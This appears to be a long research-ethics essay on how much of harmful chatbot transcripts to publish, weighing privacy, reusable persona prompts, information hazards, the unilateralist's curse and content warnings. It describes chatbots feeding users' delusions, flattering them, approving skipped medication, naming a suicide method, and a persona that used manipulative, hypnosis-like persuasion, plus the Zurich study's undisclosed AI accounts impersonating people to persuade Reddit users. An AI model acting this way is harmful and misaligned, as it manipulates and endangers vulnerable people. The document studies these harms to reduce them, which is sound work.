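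At one point the man feared that other people had broken into the chat and stolen his rituals. The rituals seemed to work for them but not for him, and Lopez thought he was close to realising that the magic wasn't real. The chatbot quickly offered another explanation. It also assured him he could summon material support, although he had said he could barely afford housing.

Lopez printed the persona prompt and long excerpts from the chatbot's side, arranged by stage. She raised and conceded the main objection, that her account could work as a set of instructions. She answered that there were already many manipulators, that AI systems were now manipulating people too, and that bad actors could work out the methods fairly easily, but readers needed to recognise them. She also wanted readers to see the reason for her main advice, which was to avoid letting a person or an AI change your picture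 of yourself during the conversation itself.

Some of her evidence supports this argument. After describing the technique, she found another user's persona prompts, which gave explicit instructions for very similar steps. That user had already been spreading versions of them, so at least part of the method was public.

Other evidence weakens this argument. Lopez, who had documented 115 cases of what she called AI parasitism, wrote that she had never seen this specific technique before and could not find it described as a known method in hypnosis or therapy. If it was new to her, it was probably new to most manipulators. An orderly explanation is also easier to learn from than prompts scattered across a forum.

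Lopez's argument about recognition justifies explaining the technique and giving an example or two, but probably not as many excerpts as she included. She told readers they could skip several of them, which suggests that her argument did not depend on those. She also showed that a very short example can work. Early in the post, she told readers that, as good rationalists, they surely cared about their mental security, then explained in a footnote that she had just appealed to their self-image in the way she was warning them about.

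After the persona prompt was printed, a reader who normally never commented tried it on two versions of GPT-4o. One mostly ignored the prompt. The other at first sounded like a therapist, but when the reader increased the randomness of its replies, the conversation became very strange and felt like an attempt at hypnotism. Lopez tried the prompt on GPT-5 and got a similar character that was more careful to present itself as part of a story. These informal tests helped other readers judge her claims, but they also show that people will run a prompt if they can copy it.

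Lopez initially left out the man's side of the conversation because the chat contained his full name and location. One reader accepted this reason but objected that, without his messages, nobody could tell how much he had shaped ChatGPT's replies. Lopez agreed that this was fair and posted screenshots of both sides of the early conversation, omitting a few of the repeated cycles.

After reading the screenshots, one commenter thought that ChatGPT had simply treated the exchange as creative writing. It did not readily take on a character at first, then built on whatever the man seemed to like, and he later added details of his own. Lopez found this a broadly plausible explanation of how the character arose. But she thought that once the man took the character seriously, its apparent intentions had real consequences, whatever their origin.

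The two did not reach agreement, but the commenter could not have made this case from the chatbot's messages alone. Readers who see only one side of a conversation can easily overestimate how much that side controlled it.

### Identifying someone from a quotation

Leaving out the man's messages may have given him little privacy. He had shared the conversation publicly, so a search for one of the chatbot's sentences might lead to a page with his name on it. Lopez also described the man's projects and where he had promoted them, which could help someone find him.

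A quotation is more likely to identify someone if its words are unusual and also appear somewhere public. A search engine cannot find a sentence that exists only in a private account. Moore and colleagues quote one participant's message, "I think I love you", which would identify nobody even if it were public, because the words are so common.

A distinctive phrase carries more risk of identifying someone. One of the team's summaries includes the name of a physics theory that a participant developed with a chatbot. People with such theories often publish them. In 35 of Lopez's 115 cases, the user had started a project such as a website, an online community or a code repository. If this participant published the theory, its name could be enough to find them. Software that looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers could easily miss such a phrase.

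Sometimes the facts identify a person more readily than the quoted words do. One participant began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and friends might recognise that story even from a paraphrase. Similarly, the bereaved woman's age, her brother's profession and the time since his death narrow the search for her much more than the phrases López González quotes from her chat logs, which would probably identify nobody.

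Press coverage could also help identify participants, because some of the 19 had already shared their logs with journalists and appeared in prominent articles. A reader who matched a summary to an article could link everything else in the summary, such as sexual role play or a psychiatric history, to a named person. Someone who has spoken publicly about one part of an experience may still want the rest kept private.

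A breach would also hurt later research. The Stanford project SPIRALS invites people who have had harmful experiences with chatbots to describe them and, if they wish, share their transcripts. Fewer people would take part if earlier participants had lost their anonymity.

### Chat logs in the news

Journalists bring chat logs to a much wider public than researchers do. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 reports with enough information to classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records.

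These figures are based on articles, so a case that many outlets covered counts many times. They still show a serious gap in the evidence, because nobody can tell from a chat log alone what made its user ill. Somebody also chooses which passages to release, and readers of the article usually can't compare them with the rest of the log.

Of the 61 reports, 35 had a suicide death as the outcome. The evidence that a text can harm its readers is strongest for coverage of suicide, so these articles may pose a greater risk to the public than the research papers do. But Hudon recorded only what evidence the articles relied on, not how much of the chatbot's text they printed, and an article can rely on a log while quoting only a sentence of it.

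### The experiment in Zurich

Researchers at the University of Zurich withheld an entire paper for reasons that had little to do with the danger of the text. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They did not disclose that an AI had written the comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Others tailored their arguments to personal details, such as age and political views, that a language model had inferred from people's earlier posts.

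The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. They objected that nobody had consented to take part, and feared that publishing the results would encourage more such experiments. The university at first replied that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. After widespread criticism, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish.

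This decision may discourage other covert experiments, but it did little to keep the material from readers, because the comments had appeared on a public forum and a draft of the paper had already circulated. The draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. People can still repeat that figure, but other researchers cannot properly check it without a full paper and its data.

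### Privacy as the usual reason for withholding

The table compares these decisions. The studies with simulated users had no private transcripts to protect.

| Project | Released | Withheld | Stated reason | Main cost to other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs of 19 users | Summaries, short quotations, codebook, software and labels | Full transcripts | Anonymity | They cannot check labels against messages |
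| DelusionEval | 725 windows, under an agreement | Longer stretches of conversation | Anonymity | They cannot repeat the test of longer histories |
| Hua's simulations | Characters, instructions and full transcripts | No real transcripts involved | None | The simulated users may be unrealistic |
| Psychosis-bench | Code | No real transcripts involved | None | Developers may train models to pass known scenarios |
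| MIT simulations | List of cases, grading instructions and sample messages | No real transcripts involved | None | The conversations may not reflect real crises |
| Lopez's case study | Persona prompt, long excerpts and, later, part of the user's side | The rest of the user's side | Privacy | They cannot fully judge who led the conversation |
| Zurich experiment | No final paper, though a draft circulated | Full results | Researchers' own decision, after objections about consent | They cannot properly check the main result |

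Privacy is the usual stated reason for withholding material in this group. Both Stanford studies and Lopez's case study withheld material for this reason, as did Morrin and colleagues, who withheld written accounts. The Zurich dispute was mainly about consent. None of these researchers said they withheld text because it could harm readers, although the DelusionEval agreement does guard against misuse.

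The simulations offer a rough check on whether researchers' stated reasons for withholding transcripts match their priorities. A chatbot's encouragement to jump reads much the same whether a person or a program wrote the message before it. If researchers had withheld real transcripts mainly to protect readers, they should have been nearly as cautious with simulated ones. Hua published all of his simulated transcripts and recommended that people look at them. However, he and the Stanford team decided separately, and he might have been equally open with real transcripts if privacy had allowed it.

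These are only a few projects, and the researchers may have had concerns they didn't state. Moore and colleagues put a warning about self-harm, trauma and violence at the start of their chat-log paper, so they had considered their readers. But the university ethics boards that approved both Stanford studies exist mainly to protect the people being studied, so a team applying to one may never have to explain how its quotations could affect readers.

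Rules that protect study participants often protect readers too, because they keep most of the text from being published. Readers lose that protection when a program plays the user or when a real user agrees to publish everything, though the text may be just as harmful to read.

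## Deciding how much of a transcript to publish

Even when privacy rules allow publication, researchers still have to choose how much of a transcript to show. A paper can report counts, paraphrase the chatbot, quote a few words or print many pages, and each option supports different claims.

### Reasons for openness and for restraint

Published text lets other people find mistakes and propose other explanations, as readers of Hua's and Lopez's transcripts did.

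Quoting real sentences also helps warn the public. A woman whose brother says his chatbot has awakened may recognise the pattern more easily from two quoted replies than from the word "sycophancy". Kirk and colleagues see describing harmful text in research as a first step towards tackling it, and think researchers cannot reasonably avoid all work that risks harm.

Openness probably matters most for holding companies to account. AI companies have far more chat logs than any researcher and decide what to report about them. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They would include borderline cases, in which a worrying pattern led to no reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. Bostrom points out that policies restricting information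 have often served special interests, and a company that withholds an embarrassing transcript to protect readers also protects its own reputation.

The main argument for restraint is that a team can release more of a transcript later but cannot recall copies of what it has already published. Nobody has measured how often transcripts harm their readers, so it is worth keeping the choice open until somebody does.

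Publishing transcripts may also change what people are willing to say. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The study found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. People who have been through a delusional spiral might similarly share less with researchers, or edit their logs before sharing them.

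These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different amounts of text and different readers. A warning to the public takes a few sentences. Checking a study's labels takes thousands of messages, but only a few other researchers will do it. Holding a company to account may take a long excerpt, but a regulator or court can read it without the public seeing it.

### A procedure for one transcript

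1. State the claim that the text must support, before choosing any passages. If the claim is that the chatbot made someone ill, no amount of quotation will support it.
2. List the possible harms to readers, the possible misuse and the possible harms to the person quoted. These need separate lists because they have different remedies. Removing names protects the user but leaves a suicide method intact, and a content warning will not deter someone who wants to copy a persona prompt.
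3. Find out what is already public. Search for the distinctive phrases and for the user's story. If a passage is widely available, printing it again adds little risk, but a persona prompt in a forum thread with 40 views is hardly public at all. A public passage can also lead a reader straight to the user's name.
4. Choose the least exposing form that still supports the claim. If no acceptable form supports it, weaken the claim or drop it.
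5. Ask someone outside the team to review the choice. People who have read a transcript for months stop noticing how strange or upsetting it is, and they usually want to publish. A clinician, a person who has recovered from a similar experience and somebody who tries to identify the user from the draft would each notice different problems.
6. Record the reason. One or two sentences for each omission are enough, including what would change the decision. Kirk and colleagues offer a checklist, HarmCheck, for reporting how a study handled harmful text.

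For most passages, this decision should take a minute. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and that seems right for a chatbot's praise of somebody's essay.

Someone who favors openness by default could object to starting from the version that exposes readers to the least. They would start from the full transcript and remove only what is likely to cause a specific harm. Under either approach, the team would remove suicide methods. The approaches differ on passages such as a long mystical speech, where harm to a few readers is plausible but unproven. For those passages, starting with less seems better because the team can add text later, provided that it does reconsider.

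### Forms of release, from least to most exposing

| Form | What it can show | What evidence it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and codes | How often the chatbot did something | Wording, tone and any way to check a label against its message |
| Paraphrase | What the chatbot claimed or advised | Exact wording, so readers depend on the researcher's interpretation |
| Invented example | How a pattern works | All evidence that the pattern occurred |
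| Short excerpt | What the chatbot wrote at one point | The surrounding conversation, and whether the passage is typical |
| Redacted transcript | The order of events and who introduced each idea | Personal details that may explain why a reply was persuasive |
| Full transcript | Everything in the log | Only what the log never recorded, such as sleep, drugs and earlier symptoms |

This order ranks the options by how much original text readers see, which does not always match the risk. A paraphrase can convey a suicide method as well as a quotation can. An invented example may teach a manipulative technique better than a real one because its author has left out the distractions. A short excerpt that contains a persona prompt is riskier than fifty redacted pages without it.

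Invented examples need a clear label, since a reader who mistakes one for real will overestimate the researcher's evidence. Kirk and colleagues marked their invented peer review as synthetic.

A paper can combine counts, which show how common a behaviour was, with a few short excerpts, which let readers judge whether the researcher's label for it is reasonable. This combination supports most claims about what a chatbot did. It is weakest for claims about who led whom, because the researcher chose the excerpts and different ones might suggest another conclusion.

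Researchers can put redacted or full transcripts under controlled access, so that approved people can check the order of events and the selection of excerpts while everyone else reads only the paper. A whole transcript that 50 researchers read may well do less harm than one paragraph in a national newspaper. But somebody has to keep vetting applicants for years, and the people who most need a warning will never apply. The rules may also exclude journalists, who do much of the work of holding companies to account.

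### Prompts with a record of success

A persona prompt needs more caution than a reply of the same length. The reply is fixed text that a chatbot wrote for one person at one moment, but anyone who copies the prompt can start a new conversation in which a chatbot will respond to whatever they say. Most of the evidence of harm concerns conversations of that kind rather than people reading text.

A prompt is even more useful when it is published with evidence that it worked. If one in 50 home-made prompts produced the intended character (an invented figure), someone working alone would need about 50 attempts on average. With a successful prompt from a paper, they would need only one or two. If the paper also names the model and describes the results, the reader knows where to use the prompt and what to expect. Bostrom observes that just showing that something is possible can encourage others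 to try it.

Publishing a prompt saves readers less effort if it already circulates. About half of the few circulating prompts that Lopez tried worked, so a curious person could find a working one in about two attempts. Prompts can also stop working when developers replace their models. Both points weaken the case for secrecy, but also the case for printing the prompt, because a prompt that no longer works is poor evidence about current chatbots.

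A paper can usually report how often a prompt worked and what sort of character it produced without printing the prompt, but the developer may need the exact wording to fix the problem. Under the Code of Ethics of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's procedure for disclosing it. The same approach would work for a persona prompt, even though it isn't quite a security vulnerability.

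### An invented transcript, step by step

Every detail of this case is invented. Daniel, a man in his forties, spent six weeks talking with a chatbot about a hum in his block of flats. The log has 1,400 messages and begins with a persona prompt that he copied from a forum. The chatbot came to treat the hum as a message meant for him, advised him not to tell his sister and approved when he skipped his medicine. In the fifth week he mentioned suicide, and the chatbot named a method in one reply. Daniel has recovered and has agreed to let everything be published.

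The team writes in its draft that the chatbot drove Daniel into psychosis. They can't show this from the log, so they replace it with the narrower claim that the chatbot asserted the hum was a message before Daniel did.

They then list the harms. The reply about suicide could endanger a suicidal reader, and readers who already find messages in everyday sounds might believe the chatbot's explanation of the hum applies to them. Other people could reuse the persona prompt. Readers could also recognise Daniel and his sister, and only Daniel has consented to that.

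Daniel posted two of the chatbot's poems under his own name, and both can be found with a search, so quoting either would identify him and, through him, his sister. A local newspaper has also written about the hum. The persona prompt appears in one forum thread that few people have opened.

The team needs to quote only eleven words to support its claim. On day 3, Daniel asked whether the hum was "just the pipes". On day 9, the chatbot told him it was "a message, and not a machine". He still called it "the noise" that evening, and first called it a message on day 12. These quotations show the order of events, but they cannot show that Daniel never called the hum a message before day 9. The team therefore has two people read all his messages up to day 9, reports the result, and offers a redacted log under controlled access so that others can check.

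The paper paraphrases the advice about his sister and his medicine, because the exact words do not matter there, and describes the persona prompt in one sentence. It reports that one reply included a suicide method but leaves out the method itself, which the team also removes from the redacted log.

An outside reviewer finds the newspaper article in five minutes, so the team changes "a hum in his block of flats" to "a recurring sound at home". Finally, they record their reasons: "We omitted the persona prompt because readers could reuse it, and part of one reply because it names a suicide method. Our claim does not depend on the omitted text."

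### Estimating the expected harm

If the team is still unsure whether to put the redacted log on a public website, a rough calculation can show which of their assumptions matters most. To estimate how many readers the log would seriously harm, they can multiply the number of readers by the share who are vulnerable, and then by the chance that the log seriously harms a vulnerable reader who would have been fine with the quotations alone.

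The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people read the log, 2% of them are vulnerable, and reading it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm for each vulnerable reader. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.2. If access is controlled and only 50 people read the log, one of them is vulnerable, and the expected number harmed is 0.001.

Publishing the log could also prevent harm by helping clinicians and families recognise similar cases. Suppose that publishing it would prevent 0.05 serious harms on average, and that controlled access would prevent 0.04.

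The chance of harm is the least certain figure because nobody has measured it, so the team should try different values and see which ones change their choice. The table shows the harms prevented minus the harms caused, compared with publishing only the quotations.

| Added chance of harming a vulnerable reader (invented) | Public log (invented) | Controlled access (invented) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
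| 1 in 20 | −9.95 | −0.01 | Quotations only |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.15 | +0.039 | Controlled access |
| 1 in 10,000 | +0.03 | +0.040 | Controlled access |
| 1 in 100,000 | +0.048 | +0.040 | Public log |

With these numbers, controlled access is best whenever the chance of harm is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 25. The team only needs to decide whether the chance plausibly falls outside that range.

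The benefits are also guesses, and changing them can change which option is better. If controlled access prevented only 0.025 harms, the public log would be the better choice at any chance below about 1 in 8,000. The calculation also leaves out the work of vetting applicants and the value of holding a company to account, which is hard to express as a number of harms prevented. A team that cares a lot about accountability could reasonably publish more than this table supports.

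### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding part of a transcript may achieve little if other people have the same text. A user might give a chat log to two research groups and a newspaper, and any of them could publish it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning groups can take an action that affects everyone. Each group estimates, with some random error, whether acting would do more good than harm. A harmful action still happens if just one group is too optimistic. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments were thought to know its mechanism, and all had kept it secret, but in the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was more harmful.

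Suppose *N* groups each have a text that nobody should publish, and each group has a probability *p* of wrongly publishing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error for each, the chance that all ten withhold the text is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each group would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%.

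Real groups read the same studies and consult the same experts, so their errors are not independent. If all ten made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%. For real groups, it is probably between 10% and 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss three kinds of remedy. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. If they cannot talk, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, a group should act only if its estimate of the benefit is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two groups, and more than one standard deviation above zero when there are four. Each group can also defer to others, for example by following an existing institution's rules or taking a vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though few people would accept that. If ten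 independent groups each had a 10% error rate, a majority would wrongly favour release in only about one in 7,000 cases.

Before publishing a text that others have held back, researchers should ask them why. If they can't ask, they should consider that they may simply be more optimistic than the others.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* limits the argument by pointing out that the curse arises only in groups that fail to allow for it, as the original paper largely recognised. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses a difficulty for their principle, which could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that either people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so some extra boldness helped, or the world was lucky.

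Their discussion of whistle-blowers is the part most relevant to chatbots. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have opposed the leak. A vote among the people with access would have kept the papers secret, even if a vote that included the public might have released them. The people who can see a company's chat logs mostly work for the company, so their agreement to keep a harmful conversation private would be weak evidence that secrecy is right.

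The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block publication. If five co-authors and an ethics board must all agree, and each has, say, a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 47% chance that at least one will refuse. A team that keeps adding reviewers to avoid releasing too much may therefore withhold material it should publish.

### Roko's basilisk

Visible attempts to suppress a text can attract readers to it. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* describes a well-known example from that site, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In July 2010 the user Roko argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so reading the argument would supposedly put someone at risk. The name comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

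Most commenters rejected the argument. Once the AI existed, punishing people for their past choices could not make it exist any sooner, so it would have no reason to waste resources on punishment. But Roko said that one person who worked in the field had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry comment, then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban led other websites to discuss the argument. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, became the main source of information about it. RationalWiki assumed that LessWrong's users had accepted the argument, and the ban made it hard for them to correct this on their own site. By 2014 the basilisk had appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and in a *Slate* article that called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

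Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He had worried that some variant might work, and he saw no benefit in exposing anyone to the idea. Researchers use similar reasoning when they leave out a passage that none of their claims requires. His mistake was mostly in how he suppressed the idea. His anger suggested that the danger was real, and the ban left other people to explain what had happened.

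LessWrong draws the lesson that people should be careful about visibly suppressing dangerous information, but cautions that this was one unusual incident. Famous failures also make suppression look less effective than it is, because nobody writes articles about texts that were quietly and successfully withheld. And an argument said to endanger its readers might have spread even without a ban.

It is safer to leave a passage out of the first version of a transcript than to delete it later. The paper should state what kind of material is missing and why. A note like "We omitted the user's address" gives readers little to be curious about, whereas "this reply is too dangerous to print" can make them want to read it.

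### What publication rules require

Biology journals have faced similar conflicts. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help weapons makers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice about them. Bostrom and colleagues note that the agreement had no legal force but may have reduced the unilateralist's curse, because if one journal refused a paper, its author could not simply take it to another in the group.

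AI conferences rely more on authors to describe the risks of their own work. At NeurIPS, reviewers flag papers that raise ethical problems they cannot assess themselves, and specialist reviewers then suggest how to reduce the harm. NeurIPS (2026) emphasises that this process is not disciplinary and that the conference rejects papers on ethical grounds only rarely, for gross violations. Many AI researchers post their papers online before conference review, so advice about a dangerous excerpt may come too late.

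The rules on research participants are stricter. ACM (2021), the policy of a large computing society, covers all the society's journals and conferences, including the one that published Moore and colleagues' study of 19 users. Its definition of research on human subjects includes analysing identifiable private information about a living person, so it covers a study of private chat logs even if the researchers never speak to the users. Authors must get approval from an ethics board where local rules require it. ACM can demand proof before or after publication, and the penalties include retraction. CHI's *ACM Publication Policies* repeats the retraction warning for CHI 2027, a conference on how people use computers.

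*Research Ethics*, from the machine learning conference ICML, similarly requires evidence that authors followed their institution's ethics approval procedure or qualified for an exemption. It also expects reasonable efforts to keep people from being identifiable. For independent researchers, who may have no ethics board, the NeurIPS code accepts an equivalent informal process, such as a review by peers. These rules may not apply to a purely simulated conversation, because it involves no living person's data.

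Other rules push authors to publish more. USENIX, which runs a major computer security conference, said it would reject 2026 papers if their authors withheld data or code without a satisfactory reason. It gave interview transcripts as an example of what authors might withhold on ethical grounds, but still expected them to release everything else. For 2027, USENIX (2026) requires an appendix on open science but only recommends one on ethics. In the 2026 template for ACM CCS, another security conference, authors are asked to list everything needed to evaluate their main results and to justify each item they cannot share. Acceptable reasons include the safety or privacy of the people studied and the risks of releasing adversarial methods, which could include a working persona prompt.

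Controlled access usually satisfies these rules if the process is reliable. For papers that introduce datasets, NeurIPS requires that reviewers can get the data without personally asking the lead researcher. It allows restricted access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, through an established and efficient process. Offering to share transcripts "on request" would therefore fail, but providing access through a university-run agreement might pass.

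ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences in natural language processing, offers the most useful model for recording reasons. Authors who submit papers must complete its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. They have to say whether they discussed risks, how they checked the data for identifying details and offensive content, and how they obtained consent. If a search could still identify the people quoted, the paper should discuss how someone might misuse the data. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, but systematic failure to give reasons leads to rejection without review. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the conferences publish each accepted paper's completed checklist, starting with EMNLP 2025, so readers can see the authors' reasons.

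Few of these rules deal directly with harm to a paper's readers. ACL Rolling Review comes closest, with a question about risks that covers unintended harm. It asks authors to consider vulnerable communities and warns that ethics board approval does not excuse them from discussing the wider effects of their work. A team that quotes a delusional transcript could answer the question about risks by explaining what each excerpt might do to a reader and why the paper needs it.

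## Presenting the passages that are published

Kirk and colleagues give detailed advice on preparing the passages a team has chosen to print, placing them on the page and checking how they read there. They wrote for researchers who study hate speech, misinformation and stereotypes, but most of their advice also suits chatbot transcripts. Some of it rests on little evidence, though, and the best-known device, the content warning, has done poorly in trials.

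### Protecting the people who handle the raw text

Before the work starts, everyone on the team should know what the study is for and what they are likely to read. Kirk and colleagues want at least one member to have done similar work or, failing that, the team to review earlier research thoroughly. The team should check in often during the project. Annotators need a person to talk to and a way to report problems anonymously, and even a chance to complain to colleagues is useful.

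The team can also limit how much anyone reads. Programmers can build their software with dummy text and switch to the real messages only at the end. Some machine learning methods need fewer labelled examples, so annotators have less to read. Masking harmful words might also help, but it can interfere with the work, because an annotator judging whether a reply is flattering, for example, needs to read the flattery.

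Psychological support should be available throughout the study. Few research groups can pay for their own counsellor, so Kirk and colleagues suggest university services or free public resources. When the study ends, the whole team should discuss what went wrong and what surprised them, with annotators speaking as equals.

One of their examples is a study of a large image collection that contained pornography and racist captions. The researchers took turns viewing the worst material and worked away from the lab so that nobody else would see the screen. This protected bystanders but left each researcher alone with the images, which made the regular check-ins more important.

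Kirk and colleagues report no trial of these steps. The closest evidence on coping techniques comes from *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025). Researchers trained people in distraction and reappraisal (thinking about a picture in a less upsetting way), then showed them unpleasant images behind warning screens. People reported less distress when the screen told them to use one of the techniques. In a second, randomized study, instructions to use distraction also reduced distress. Reappraisal seems the better technique to teach at the briefing, because a distracted annotator would label messages badly. But these were brief studies of pictures, and the results may differ for people who read messages for months.

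Peer reviewers also need some protection. An editor can describe the material in the invitation so that a reviewer can decline before opening the file. Authors can put their longest excerpts in a separate document. Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, argue that people who do not want to read offensive examples should still be able to do research on offensive language. A main text that makes sense without the excerpts would let them do so.

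Authors may also face harassment after publication. One of Kirk's papers, on gender bias in language models, led to a wave of misogynistic attacks on her. She and her colleagues advise authors to warn their employer's press and legal offices in advance, remove private contact details from the web and feel free to refuse interviews.

### Four steps for the printed page

For the paper itself, Kirk and colleagues adapt four steps from journalism, which they call preview, distance, disclaim and respect.

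Authors should keep harmful examples off the first page and put a clearly visible warning at least a page before the first example, so that readers know what is coming.

Authors can distance themselves from their examples by formatting them all alike, printing them in grey or laying a watermark over them. They can also use placeholders, as in "I hate [IDENTITY]", which shows how a hateful sentence works without insulting any particular group.

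Disclaimers matter most for false claims. Authors should put a correction next to the claim, cite evidence for the correction and say where the claim came from. If naming the exact source would identify someone, the platform and month may be enough.

Authors should respect the people in the data by removing identifying details, avoiding demeaning descriptions and trying to read the text as those people would. A user who has recovered from a delusion may read the paper, and "the participant believed" is kinder than "the delusional subject insisted" and no less accurate.

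Their checklist, HarmCheck, covers these steps and protecting the research team. Authors answer each part with a short statement. The answers in the last column are invented.

| Part of HarmCheck | What authors report | Possible answer in a paper on delusional transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Who was at risk, and how the team protected its members | Two annotators shared the messages about suicide and could pass any of them on |
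| Preview | Where the warnings are and whether they describe the harm | A notice after the abstract describes the quotations in section 4 |
| Distance | How readers can tell the examples from the authors' own words | Every quotation is short and sits inside a sentence of analysis |
| Disclaim (optional) | Where each example came from and how the authors corrected it | The correct fact comes before each false claim |
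| Respect | How the authors protected people's dignity and privacy | Each user read the passages about them before publication |

Kirk and colleagues filled in HarmCheck for three earlier papers, one of them by Kirk. This showed that a study of online rumours did not label the false rumours where it printed them, although it had recorded which ones were false.

It is unclear how many papers have used HarmCheck since 2022. The chat-log study by Moore and colleagues opens with a warning, but that doesn't show it used HarmCheck, because papers already carried warnings before Kirk and colleagues recommended them. Nozza and Hovy found that, of 150 papers from 2021 that printed profanities, fewer than 20% carried a disclaimer. Repeating their count on recent papers would show whether disclaimers have become more common.

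### What content warnings achieve

A warning is supposed to help people avoid distressing material or prepare for it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies that tested whether warnings do this. Most of the studies randomly assigned people to see a warning or not, showed them something distressing and measured their reactions straight away.

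The effect sizes below come from Life in Mind's summary of the 2022 preprint, and the numbers of studies come from *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the published paper.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning, in standard deviations (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
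| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

Warnings made people more anxious beforehand and no less distressed afterwards. The increase in anxiety was 0.43 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a warning was more anxious than about two thirds of those who did not. The findings on avoidance were mixed, according to the published abstract, because warnings sometimes made people more likely to look at the material.

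The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a review by suicide-prevention researchers, points out that the studies mostly covered Western adults and measured only immediate reactions. Many young people have told the reviewers that they want warnings on posts about self-harm and suicide. The reviewers still think that how someone shares distressing material matters more than whether a warning comes first, and they worry that warnings could become a formality.

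In a later study outside the laboratory, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week and noted each warning they saw, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025). Nearly 90% of those who saw one looked at the content anyway, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The study did not compare content with and without warnings, so it cannot show whether the warnings changed anyone's behaviour. But it suggests that few vulnerable readers will stop at a warning. Students expect otherwise, however. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% thought a warning would make them avoid the material, and 71% thought it would make other people do so.

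The wording of a warning may make some difference. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, describes a trial in which 143 adults watched a violent 12-minute film. Beforehand, one group read a detailed warning about the violence and the reactions it might cause, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. Anxiety was similar in all three groups, but over the next three days people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one.

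*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this trial and a second study that warnings are most beneficial when they specify the content and the likely reactions. "Least harmful" might describe the trial's result better, because the group that saw only an age restriction did not have the extra memories either.

Another argument for warnings is that they show consideration. In the film trial, all three groups felt respected, including the one that got no proper warning. *Trigger warnings fall flat, but safe spaces build trust in the classroom* (Flinders University, 2025) describes an experiment with 738 American students. Students trusted an instructor more after hearing that they were in a safe space, but trigger warnings did not seem to make them feel more supported.

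Kirk and colleagues knew that warnings might reinforce harm and judged that the benefits probably outweighed this risk. A short, specific notice still seems reasonable, since it adds only one sentence and a few readers will use it, but it does not justify printing a riskier passage.

A notice about a delusional transcript also has to avoid making people want to read it. A plain description of the content is less enticing and more useful than a dramatic warning. An example is "Section 4 quotes a chatbot that encouraged a user's false belief that neighbours were watching him, which some readers may find upsetting." In contrast, "Warning: this AI output may destabilise you" is vague about the content and makes the output sound powerful, which would attract a reader who believes that chatbots are hidden minds.

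### Masking words

Authors who quote slurs often replace some letters with asterisks. Nozza and Hovy found no shared practice in the papers they surveyed. Some authors hid one vowel, some two letters, and others nearly the whole word. A few papers masked the same word in two ways, or masked one slur and printed another in full. Others introduced spelling mistakes that made a familiar word look like a new one. These practices are hardest on readers who learned English as a second language, because they may not recognise a masked word and cannot easily look it up.

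Nozza and Hovy recommend hiding only the first vowel of a word. They provide a list of 203 words in five languages and software that can mask or restore them. This would make papers easier to read, but it may do little to protect readers, because the words stay recognisable. Nozza and Hovy accept that a masked word still conveys a negative emotion. The clearer benefit is that fewer copies of the exact word appear online.

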